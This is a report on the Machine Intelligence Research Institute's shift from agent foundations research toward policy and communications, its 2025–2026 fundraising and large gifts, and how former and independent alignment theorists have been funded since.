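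This was not a judgment on agent foundations research, which had continued on a smaller scale. In the same post, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. The first, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, describes agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. The second, infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoning when the true environment may not be among the possibilities the reasoner can consider. MIRI continued to support agent foundations through 2021 and 2022 while its leaders looked for a better overall plan.

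### The strategy update of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, published MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. It had three objectives, in this order:

1. Policy: make it more likely that major governments agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them secure.
2. Communications: explain MIRI's view of the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
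3. Research: continue a range of projects, including technical alignment research and studies that support the first two objectives.

MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and somewhat more hopeful about politics. It thought the whole field, itself included, had made little progress on the core difficulties of alignment. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) would arrive in nine years, which left little time for slow theoretical research.

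The hope came from the public reaction to AI in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that named extinction as a risk. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum at which the majority leader asked participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

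One staff member dissented in the update, agreeing that MIRI could help with regulation in the short term but arguing that research was what it did best. They thought agent foundations could, for example, contribute theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and that technical arguments might persuade government advisers and AI companies better than philosophical ones. Under this plan, theoretical research would have supported MIRI's new policy goals rather than being done for its own sake.

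The update mentioned plans to expand the research team so that it could communicate its results better, and did not announce the end of the agent foundations team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still described MIRI as "continuing to support various technical research programs", though these ranked below its new top priority.

### The end of the agent foundations team

That spring MIRI's leaders were already deciding what to do with the team. Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the process took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI then announced that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of June to work as independent researchers. MIRI called this "parting ways", while Demski wrote that it had "eliminated" the team. He still had no funding more than a month later.

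Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within MIRI. According to the announcement, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work could produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, as it was for AI Impacts. They rejected both options but did not say why in the announcement. MIRI did accept at least one such arrangement, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists it as one of two charities receiving the 2024 money for Sam Eisenstat's research.

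A reader objected in a comment on the announcement that the decision fit poorly with MIRI's new goal, because anyone who wants to pause AI presumably wants to use the extra time for something, such as research on the problems that MIRI thinks people must solve. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders as a group did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought its existence was good on balance. MIRI remained open to other alignment research, including work that would be useful only after a pause.

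The leaders' longer-term views explain part of this. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment. They wanted humanity to halt AI, find ways to make people more intelligent, and leave the problem to those people. On that view, today's theorems matter less, although later researchers might still find them useful. MIRI could also reason that the research would be useless without a pause, so winning one should come first. But a research team is hard to put back together, which weakens this argument. If its members take other jobs, their shared knowledge may be lost by the time a pause begins.

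Another commenter first thought MIRI had made a serious mistake, but no longer thought so after talking with the team. The researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda in an organization that believed in their work. That advantage depended on finding funders, and SFF's figures show that there was very little money for agent foundations in 2024.

MIRI continued some technical research. Answering a forum user's question, a member of its communications team described a new Technical Governance Team and "some alignment research (though much less than before)". The governance team studies, for example, how countries could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. At the end of 2025 MIRI was still supporting "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but gave no budget or staff numbers for it.

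### Whether money caused the change

Judging by the dates, a shortage of money is a poor explanation for MIRI's closing a research team. MIRI's reserves were lowest, relative to spending, at the end of 2020, when it began to scale back. Even then it had enough to cover more than a year of spending, expected another $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, and told donors they could wait to give. It then received the largest gift in its history but continued to shrink. Its spending was lowest in 2022, when its reserves could cover more than four years of spending.

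The conditions on the anonymous gift did not leave MIRI short of money either. At the end of 2023, MIRI could not yet use about $8.1 million of the gift, but it had about $11.6 million in other net assets, or roughly 20 months of spending. Another $2.5 million became available the next day. MIRI was also raising some salaries, which would be surprising if it were cutting research to save money. It paid Yudkowsky $573,000 in 2023, compared with $188,000 in 2022.

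MIRI could have afforded to keep the team in 2024 as well. If the team had five members, each costing as much as Garrabrant did in 2023, they would have added about $1 million a year. MIRI planned to spend roughly $6.75 million in 2025, and at that rate its $16 million would last 28 months. With the five researchers it would last 25 months, still above MIRI's target of two years.

Money may have had a weaker influence, by making it more important for MIRI to choose between projects. MIRI wanted to hire for its communications and governance teams, and each researcher it kept would have left less money for those hires. It also faced its first fundraising campaign in years without knowing whether its old donors would support its new strategy. But its leaders decided against agent foundations because they expected it to produce little in time.

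MIRI probably did not change its strategy to attract donations, since it made the change before finding out how donors would respond. In December 2024 it suggested that its new message might bring in more money because it was simpler and less technical than alignment research, but thought it equally possible that the message would bring in less.

Large reserves made the change easier. Much of the money MIRI spent in 2023 and 2024 came from people who had given when it was mainly a research institute. Because they had given general support, MIRI could spend the money on advocacy without their permission. Unrestricted funding protects a theory group from impatient funders, but it also lets the group's leaders give up on theory. A donor who wanted the agent foundations team to survive would have needed to restrict the gift to that team or fund its members directly.

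### SFF's recommendation in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended no money for MIRI itself in its rounds from 2021 to 2023, although it funded AI Impacts through MIRI. In 2024 it recommended $54,000, about three days of MIRI's spending. SFF's table shows that all of it came from the Freedom Track, with nothing from the Fairness Track, the synthetic mean or the Main Track, which had $11.78 million to recommend. MIRI had already received $40,000 of this as a Speculation Grant, so the full round added $14,000.

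The most likely reason is that MIRI had little need for the money. An extra $100,000 would add little to what a group with more than two years of reserves could already do. A Recommender could admire MIRI and still prefer an applicant that was about to run out of money.

The panel may also have doubted MIRI's new strategy. MIRI's communications team was new and had yet to publish its largest projects, so recommenders could reasonably have waited to see what it produced. The panel was willing to fund advocacy by other groups, since it recommended $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, and $586,000 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to the public and policymakers.

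The size of MIRI's request might explain SFF's decision, but SFF does not publish requests. MIRI may have asked for very little in a year when it canceled its own fundraiser. In 2025, when MIRI's reserves were falling, SFF recommended a matching pledge of $1.607 million. That increase supports the explanation that SFF recommended more when MIRI needed more, but SFF also had much more money to recommend that year, and MIRI had more work to show.

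Neither figure measures SFF's opinion of agent foundations. The 2024 round took place in the second half of the year, after the team had left, so a grant to MIRI would have paid mostly for communications and governance.

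## MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and the large gifts of 2026

By late 2025 MIRI's reserves had fallen to about a third of what they were in 2021, and it held its first fundraiser in six years. The campaign raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Two donors gave another $12.9 million in early 2026. Little of this money is likely to go to agent-foundations research, because MIRI had asked for it mainly to expand its communications and governance work.

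### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

MIRI wants to keep at least two years of spending in reserve so that it can hire people and start long projects without constantly stopping to raise money. In its December appeal, it expected to end 2025 with $10 million without further donations. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million. Two years at the 2026 rate would cost $16 million, which was $6 million more than it expected to have.

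The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had promised to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for donors to give. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would have raised its reserves to $20 million. That would have been enough for two years of spending at $10 million a year, roughly the upper end of its projections.

The target therefore reflected how financially secure MIRI wanted to be. Without any donations, it could still have operated for 15 months at its planned rate of spending. The fundraiser mattered more for growth. MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, and said this depended partly on money. Past results did not suggest that $6 million was realistic, since the 2019 fundraiser had raised only a tenth of that.

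### What the 2026 budget covers

MIRI divided its median projection into three parts. Because of rounding, they add up to slightly more than $8 million.

| Part of the budget | Total | Staff | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $2.6 million | $1.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Outreach | $3.2 million | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Research | $2.3 million | $2.1 million | $0.2 million |

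These figures include $0.6–1 million for new staff.

MIRI's research is now mostly on governance. Its Technical Governance Team has studied what an international halt to the race for superintelligence would look like. In 2025 the team published a draft international agreement and took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. It planned more specific work for 2026, such as identifying the laws needed to require tamper-proof checks on how companies use their chips.

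Most of the $2.3 million went to governance, so the little alignment research that MIRI still did in-house probably got well under $1 million, likely less than keeping the agent foundations team would have cost.

Outreach was the largest part of the budget. The communications team had about seven full-time members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president. Its main project in 2025 was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and did not expect sales to help pay for its work. It hoped the book would change minds, and reported that several members of the US Congress had found it valuable. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

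### Who gave, and when

Donors gave $1,802,437, or 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for. SFF's match of $1,607,000 brought the total to $3,409,437, about 57% of the target. (MIRI also gives a total $7,000 lower, because it rounds the match to $1.6 million.) MIRI calls this its strongest fundraiser ever. That claim depends on counting the match, since donors' own gifts came to less than the $2.5 million MIRI raised in its 2017 fundraiser.

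MIRI received most of the money, $1,287,584, on or after 25 December. Before then it had received only $514,853, less than a third of what it needed to claim the full match. It received $582,427 on 31 December alone. The match expired that night, which gave supporters a strong reason to hurry, although many Americans also give in the last days of the year for tax reasons. MIRI's first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, so donors had only narrowly secured the whole match. The final figure is higher because MIRI later added items such as employers' matching gifts and cheques posted before the deadline.

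MIRI estimates that about 350 people gave. Of these, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors averaged about $3,500 each. The true averages are somewhat lower because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

Some of MIRI's old supporters were willing to fund advocacy, but the figures do not show how many of the 155 donors had given when MIRI was mainly a research institute, or how many earlier donors gave nothing this time. MIRI also points out that cryptocurrency prices fell through much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have kept some of its cryptocurrency donors from giving.

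### SFF's match and the MIRI executives on its panel

SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI in its 2025 round, the third-largest recommendation of the round and about 30 times what it had recommended for MIRI in 2024. The three Recommenders on the Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 of this, or 97%, and gave no other applicant as much. The remaining $46,000 came from the Main Track, with nothing from the Fairness Track or the synthetic mean.

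At most three people were responsible for nearly all of MIRI's match. They directed an average of $4.7 million each, so one enthusiast could have been enough. MIRI also benefited from taking the money as a matching pledge, which SFF's algorithm favours.

The published table divides the sum differently, into a pledge of $1,392,000 and a Speculation Grant of $215,000. The Speculation Grant was probably a pledge too, which would explain why MIRI treated the full amount as matching money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists individual pledges totaling $8.83 million and reports another $0.88 million in pledges that it had already awarded as Speculation Grants.

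Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Soares, its president, were two of the six Main Track Recommenders, so they helped distribute Jaan Tallinn's money in a round in which MIRI was an applicant. Given the amounts, they are very unlikely to have used this position to fund MIRI directly. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, 0.3% of the $14.97 million it had available. Even if Bourgon and Soares were responsible for all of that, it was less than 3% of the total recommended for MIRI.

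In SFF's 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the panel voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion and could not fund the project. Any other Recommender who liked the project could still fund it. In MIRI's 2025 result, nearly all the money came from another track, which looks much like what this rule would produce.

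It is unclear whether the same rule applied in 2025. Neither SFF's announcement of that year's recommendations nor its general FAQ for applicants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026) mentions one. The announcement does say that Recommenders and funders may talk to each other outside the process as much as they like.

Bourgon and Soares would also keep some influence under a ban on funding one's own employer. A Recommender who has spent months working with them may find it harder to be tough on MIRI. The two executives could affect applicants that compete with MIRI for donors or have ties to it. For example, the Main Track supplied $251,000 of the recommendation for Sam Eisenstat's agent foundations research, and half of his grant goes through MIRI as a receiving charity. That money is for his research rather than MIRI's own work, but a careful rule would cover such a case.

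Some signs are reassuring. SFF marks a recommendation as controversial when a Recommender wants to disown it publicly, and it did not mark MIRI's. SFF also named both executives, although Recommenders may choose to remain anonymous. Each may publish his own scores, which would show whether he scored MIRI at all.

### The gifts from an anonymous donor and Dustin Moskovitz

After missing its $6 million target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January an anonymous donor offered the remaining $2.9 million. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

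The table shows how long MIRI's money would last from the start of 2026, assuming it began the year with the $10 million it had expected. The table leaves out investment returns and later donations.

| Money included | Total | At $8 million a year | At $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reserves only | $10.0 million | 15 months | 12 months |
| With the fundraiser and match | $13.4 million | 20 months | 16 months |
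| With the anonymous gift as well | $16.3 million | 24 months | 20 months |
| With Moskovitz's gift as well | $26.3 million | 39 months | 32 months |

The anonymous gift was enough to bring MIRI to its goal of two years' reserves. Moskovitz's additional $10 million extended its runway into 2029 at the median budget. MIRI could instead spend about $13 million a year, well above its highest projections, and still start with two years' reserves. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, but by the figures here they grew slightly less, to 2.6 times the expected $10 million.

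Moskovitz's $10 million gift was larger than the 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) but smaller than the anonymous cryptocurrency gift of 2021. He is one of the foundation's two main donors. If the gift had come through the foundation, the largest funder in AI safety would have returned to MIRI after years without a major grant.

The gift appears to have been personal, since MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name in its announcement and does not mention Coefficient Giving. MIRI does not say why he gave or whether the foundation's staff advised him, so the gift is weak evidence of what those staff think of MIRI and even weaker evidence of what they think of agent foundations. The simplest reading is that Moskovitz wanted to support MIRI's communications and governance work, for which it had just finished a fundraiser.

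MIRI mentions no conditions on either gift and says the money lets it hire more confidently and make more ambitious plans. Its later activities fit the priorities in its appeal to donors, which said it wanted to hire someone to follow AI developments and the public's response to them. By September 2026 MIRI had taken on three projects that were not technical alignment research. It had launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and published a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international coordination on AI. It was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

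MIRI raised $16.3 million in a few months, nearly ten times the $1.667 million that SFF recommended in 2025 for seven agent foundations projects. A small part of MIRI's money would have made a great difference to the researchers on those projects, but its donors had chosen to fund an advocacy organization.

### How far MIRI depends on individual donors

MIRI relies on individual donors, but the hundreds of people giving modest amounts provided only about a ninth of the $16.3 million.

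| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF's match, paid by Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million | 10% |

Moskovitz, Tallinn and the anonymous donor together gave 89%. The fundraiser's donors paid for less than three months of MIRI's planned spending. Even if they gave the same amount every year and someone always matched it, MIRI would have to raise more than half of an $8 million budget from other sources.

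Small donors did more for MIRI than their share of its funding suggests. Their gifts unlocked Tallinn's money, and the remaining shortfall prompted the anonymous donor to give. But small donors alone could not keep MIRI near its present size.

Like much of the field, MIRI also depends on the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tallinn, who supplied 71% of the money. But MIRI can receive a personal gift without persuading a grantmaker's staff. This is an advantage for unusual work, but only if a very rich donor already knows and trusts the people doing it.

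Institutional funders used to matter more to MIRI. By July 2022 it had received a total of about $16.3 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. MIRI raised almost exactly the same amount around the turn of 2026, but the earlier grants had come over several years.

Without reserves, MIRI could hardly have survived on income that varies so much from year to year. A small theory group with six months of savings would have had to close long before the next large gift.

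### The dispute over outputs and costs

MIRI's appeal also led to an argument on the EA Forum about what MIRI owes the people it asks for money. The forum is a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The critic, a forum user named Arepo, wanted a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the last several years (*All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*).

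Arepo believed that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear that publishing it could be dangerous. To Arepo, this might be reasonable when approaching a few large private donors, but seemed a poor way to raise a substantial sum from the public. Arepo suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could list the others with their costs. For the secret projects, it could give the hours spent, the general type of project and any visible effects.

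Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that secrecy was not the main reason, and that MIRI publishes some lists of its work and, in some years, parts of its budget. It does not try to be exhaustive because it wants to be free to try many strange things, each with a small chance of success. If it had to justify each one, it might choose only projects with short, obvious paths to a result.

Sabien therefore distinguished donors who want to buy a known product from those willing to back a group's experiments, most of which may fail. MIRI was appealing to the second kind, and he thought the first kind should give it less. He added that MIRI did not feel entitled to anyone's money.

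This did not satisfy Arepo, who asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and whether the projects' goals had been worth pursuing. Other organizations with varied and changing projects, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, also have to answer such questions when they approach donors who care about effectiveness. MIRI's flexibility did not seem to be a good reason to exempt it.

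Sabien then gave his own assessment, which he said was not MIRI's position. He called both the agent foundations team and the book a "slam dunk". He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He also believed that MIRI had estimated its projects' chances of success fairly accurately, and that small, clear projects had worked out more often than large or vague ones. He gave no costs for any of the projects and no record of forecasts that a donor could check.

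His reply explains why MIRI prefers flexible donors, but it is less convincing on why those donors should do without a list of past costs. A group can report what a finished project cost without promising anything about the next one. The best argument against reporting costs is that people may stop taking risks if they expect outsiders to judge every failure. That danger is real for theoretical research, where many attempts fail, but it seems small for a book or a policy report whose results are already public.

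The fundraiser does not settle the dispute. The lack of the list that Arepo wanted did not stop almost 200 new people from giving. But donors gave less than half of what MIRI had asked them for, and two large gifts then more than made up the difference. This is roughly what one would expect if MIRI's approach works better with rich individuals than with the public, but the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the six years without a campaign could also explain it.

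SFF, MIRI's institutional backer, requires no reports after it recommends a grant and generally does not track what recipients do, although the organization that pays the grant can set its own requirements.

Sabien also said that MIRI usually decides whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the money, either in its reserves or from allies who might support that project, rather than dividing a fixed budget among competing projects. This fits its leaders' decision to end the agent foundations team while they could still afford it. It also means that a donor who gives because of MIRI's past success in theoretical research cannot expect the money to pay for more of it. Sabien counted the agent foundations team among MIRI's best investments, but MIRI had stopped funding it 18 months before the fundraiser.

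## Researchers funded outside MIRI: Eisenstat, Payor, Wentworth and others

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, the members needed other funding for their research. Sam Eisenstat stayed at MIRI on grants restricted to his own program. Abram Demski became independent and asked his readers for support. SFF has been the most visible funder of researchers in this position, and has also supported theorists who never worked at MIRI, such as John Wentworth and David Lorell.

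### After the team closed

MIRI's announcement (MIRI 2024) named only Scott Garrabrant, and the public record of what the members did next is incomplete. Neither Garrabrant nor Demski appears by name in SFF's recommendations for 2024 or 2025, though a private donor or another organization may have paid them.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same research. His main subject is "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. The hard part is trusting a more intelligent successor, because the agent cannot predict its actions in detail and has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

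Demski set up a Patreon page. He did not expect it to become his main income, though he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. The highest tier was $50 a month until readers told him to aim higher. He added a $500 tier, and someone promptly took it. At $50 each, he would have needed about 333 supporters to raise $200,000 a year, roughly the full cost of employing someone on a $100,000 salary. He was still in the field in 2026, when he mentored at a seminar on alignment theory.

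Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI theorist, left the field. He joined MIRI in June 2017 and worked on logical uncertainty and decision-making, according to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. He now works on enhancing human intelligence and raises money online, as Manifund's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* shows. He still aims to reduce the risk from AI, and his new work fits Soares and Yudkowsky's hope that more intelligent people will one day solve alignment.

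A commenter on MIRI's announcement had spent several weeks helping team members look for a fiscal sponsor, and expected to find one for most of them. The team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda, so the commenter thought the most likely short-term result was an umbrella organization for individual researchers. Another reader thought separate researchers might more easily raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

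### Sam Eisenstat's program at MIRI

Eisenstat studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep learning models before he joined MIRI. His staff profile, MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat*, lists logical uncertainty as his main subject. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each digit a probability of 10%, even though the answer is fixed. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Eisenstat looks for analogies between theories of logical uncertainty and Bayesian reasoning, the usual method of updating probabilities on evidence. He has also worked on counterfactuals, which are central to the five-and-ten problem, where an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact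 take.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for this research, including a $20,000 Speculation Grant. All of it came from the three people on the Freedom Track. The 2025 recommendation was $593,000, nearly six times as much, and had much wider support. The Main Track supplied $251,000, the Freedom Track $195,000, and the synthetic mean $147,000, which was 43% of the synthetic mean's money for agent foundations.

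Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track Recommender in both rounds, considers Eisenstat worth supporting because of his previous work, including some from 2025. Mowshowitz describes the program as two people doing research at MIRI, funded for now but with limited runway. If each costs $200,000 a year, the 2024 recommendation would have paid for about three months of their work, and the 2025 one would pay for about 18 months. If both worked full time between the two rounds, they must have had other funding.

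SFF recommended both grants for the research program rather than for MIRI as a whole. In 2025 it split the money between MIRI and Ashgro, a charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for several AI safety projects, with each due to receive $296,500. SFF does not explain the split. Because the grant is for the program, MIRI cannot use its half to promote a book or hire policy staff. MIRI's leaders may think agent foundations has little chance of succeeding in time, but they no longer have to pay for Eisenstat's work from general funds.

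This arrangement protects the research from another change in MIRI's priorities, but it also means that the large gifts MIRI received in 2026 did not automatically extend Eisenstat's funding. When his grants run out, MIRI can let the program end without cutting anything from its main budget.

Some evidence suggests that separate researchers can attract money that MIRI cannot. In 2025 the Main Track recommended more than five times as much for Eisenstat's program as for MIRI, and MIRI's allocation under the synthetic mean was zero. But all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, so Eisenstat had gained the approval of more evaluators without gaining a second funder.

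### Payor, Wentworth, Lorell and AFFINE

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made these recommendations in 2025.

| Recipient | Recommended | Speculation Grant | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's program | $593,000 | $20,000 | MIRI and Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
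| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | $20,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | None | Ashgro |

James Payor is a former MIRI researcher who studies how agents can reason about themselves and one another. He is known for Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Under the lemma, a system that can prove □(□x → x) → x can also prove x. Suppose x means "everyone in the group cooperates", and each member cooperates if it finds a proof that, if x is provable, x is true. The lemma then guarantees that they all cooperate. This reasoning lets agents that can read each other's source code trust one another, although similar logic leads an agent into a bad choice in the five-and-ten problem.

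Payor had outside funding before MIRI closed its team. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants recommended $266,000 for him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists this as a first payment of $210,000 and a second of $56,000. He does not appear in SFF's 2024 table. If the Lightspeed money had to last until the 2025 round, roughly two years, it came to about $133,000 a year.

Wentworth and Lorell were never on MIRI's staff. They work together on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds looking at the same world will tend to form the same high-level concepts. If this is right, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what it should do.

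The two express the idea mathematically with "natural latents". One example is the bias of a coin flipped in two long series. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one series from seeing the other, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. A quantity that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a natural latent. If two agents make the same predictions about the flips and each explains them with a natural latent, their latents must carry nearly the same information, even if the agents represent it differently.

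Wentworth also disagrees with MIRI's founders about how closely AI's abstractions will match human ones. MIRI's *July 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports his guess that a central difference between him and Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky expected AI to use abstractions unlike human ones. Yudkowsky replied that he did expect similar abstractions for prediction. SFF's money for Wentworth and Lorell therefore supported a different research program, with its own view of the problem, and did little to replace what MIRI had stopped funding.

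AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, was never part of MIRI. Its algorithm design grant was for Johannes Mayer, whose agent foundations work Mowshowitz calls solid. Mowshowitz has only medium confidence in recommending him to donors, but thinks more money would let him hire help. AFFINE's larger grant was for technical research, and SFF does not name the researchers.

AFFINE also tries to bring new people into the field. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, with Demski, Mayer and Vanessa Kosoy among the mentors. The organizers wanted people to think about the foundations of alignment without having to produce results. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, participants at first did not believe this and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. When later asked whether they would recommend the seminar, they gave it an average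 of 9.1 out of 10, but one month is too short to show whether it produced any researchers.

In *AFFINE Event-Prep* on Manifund, three organizers asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage so they could prepare a second seminar and raise funds for it. Manifund records $10,000 in donations.

### Smaller grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was supporting theorists outside MIRI well before 2024. Its publication *May 2021* (2021) lists $35,000 for Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four years later, SFF recommended more than seven times as much for him.

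Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants across all its causes during the period they cover. The average grant was about $37,000, enough to fund a researcher who costs $200,000 a year for roughly two months, though many independent researchers live on much less. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked LTFF not to publish reports on their grants, so public lists miss some support for individuals.

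Besides the Jha grant, Lightspeed's 2023 list includes $32,500 for "Fox Agency Research", which also looks like agent foundations from its title.

A theorist with a university job can be far cheaper to support. The philosopher Steve Petersen has developed a theory of abstraction, a subject that also matters to Wentworth and Eisenstat. *Steve Petersen seeking funding* asks for $12,000 a semester to release him from teaching a course. The university would still pay the rest of his salary, but he could spend only part of his time on alignment.

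### A salaried team compared with separate grants

Funding experienced theorists through separate grants does not seem to have cost much less than employing them at MIRI. MIRI paid Garrabrant $207,000 in 2023. In 2025, SFF recommended between $202,000 and $258,000 each for Payor, Wentworth and Lorell, and an average of $297,000 per person for Eisenstat's two-person program. SFF does not say how long each grant should last, so the yearly cost could be considerably lower.

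MIRI also has overheads, and its 2026 budget includes about 47 cents of operations spending for every dollar of outreach and research. At that rate, a researcher paid as much as Garrabrant would add about $97,000 in overheads, bringing the total to about $304,000. MIRI would save less than that if one researcher left, since most of its office and administrative costs would remain. Independent researchers have overheads too, including insurance, equipment and often a fiscal sponsor's fee.

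The bigger difference is who bears the risk. A salaried researcher is paid between grants, and MIRI's reserves could have supported its team for years, but this security lasted only as long as MIRI's leaders wanted the work to continue. Researchers with their own grants can keep working if those leaders change their minds, but they may lose their income whenever a funder's panel or budget changes.

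Speculation Grants ease the wait for a full SFF round. Payor received more than his final recommendation this way, and Wentworth and Lorell got 78% and 57% of theirs. Without early money, an independent researcher may need savings to get through the months a round takes. LTFF is faster, with a median response time of 29 days in the period Bergal and colleagues cover, but it rejected more than 60% of applications.

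Applying for funding also takes time from research. Demski had a salaried post, but he still lost much of the first half of 2024 to MIRI's decision about the team and his later search for grants and jobs. That was an unusual crisis, whereas people on short grants have to apply repeatedly. Mowshowitz thinks the constant need to plan around the next application does the most harm to the people who do the best creative work. He knows many of these applicants, but has not measured how much research time they lose.

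The lack of a team probably hurts newcomers most. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes learning about natural abstractions from Wentworth. She began studying alignment full time in January 2026, and a few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. Teaching her is a side job for him, and much of what he knows has never been properly written down. One of her first tasks is to write it up. She had left MIRI, where she managed communications, and was waiting for SFF's decision on her own application.

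AFFINE's organizers also found too few good mentors to give every newcomer one, so they built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to each other. This is cheap and may encourage independence, but it works only if somebody in the group already understands the topic. A permanent team can pay an experienced researcher to teach a junior colleague for years.

MIRI's team did not always make good use of that advantage. Demski felt burned out by its highly secret research and thought the secrecy slowed the work by cutting it off from outside feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. After leaving, he planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. Independent theorists can also meet at conferences. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day meeting on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon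 University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people.

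## ALTER and Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory CORAL

MIRI also partly funded Vanessa Kosoy's research, and she had to replace that money when MIRI changed direction. She was better placed than most to do so because the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit on whose board she served, had supported her research since 2022. Her group is now a separate organization, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). As of mid-2026, it had funding until about the end of 2027, some of it from British public bodies.

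### ALTER's many projects

David Manheim began setting up ALTER in 2021. *ALTER Israel mid-year 2022 update* (Manheim, 2022) announced its launch and reported that it had hired an operations manager and offered a job to a mathematician who would work on Kosoy's ideas. Theory was part of ALTER's work from the start, alongside other projects. ALTER (2023) lists an AI safety conference at the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, and efforts to involve Israel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which Israel has not joined. ALTER also campaigns for Israel to iodize its table salt, because it estimates that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born there by four points.

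AI policy has since become ALTER's main work. Manheim helps write international standards, including one on what counts as human oversight of an AI system. The process is slow and the standards are not binding, but ALTER (2026) expects governments and courts to rely on them when deciding whether a company has followed good practice.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

In learning theory, a branch of computer science, researchers prove how well an algorithm can perform after seeing a given amount of data. Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda" tries to extend this field into a mathematical theory of agents. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of alignment research, describes a theory that would cover both humans and the AI systems people want, and would define what it means for two such agents to be aligned. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that researchers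 could then prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works.

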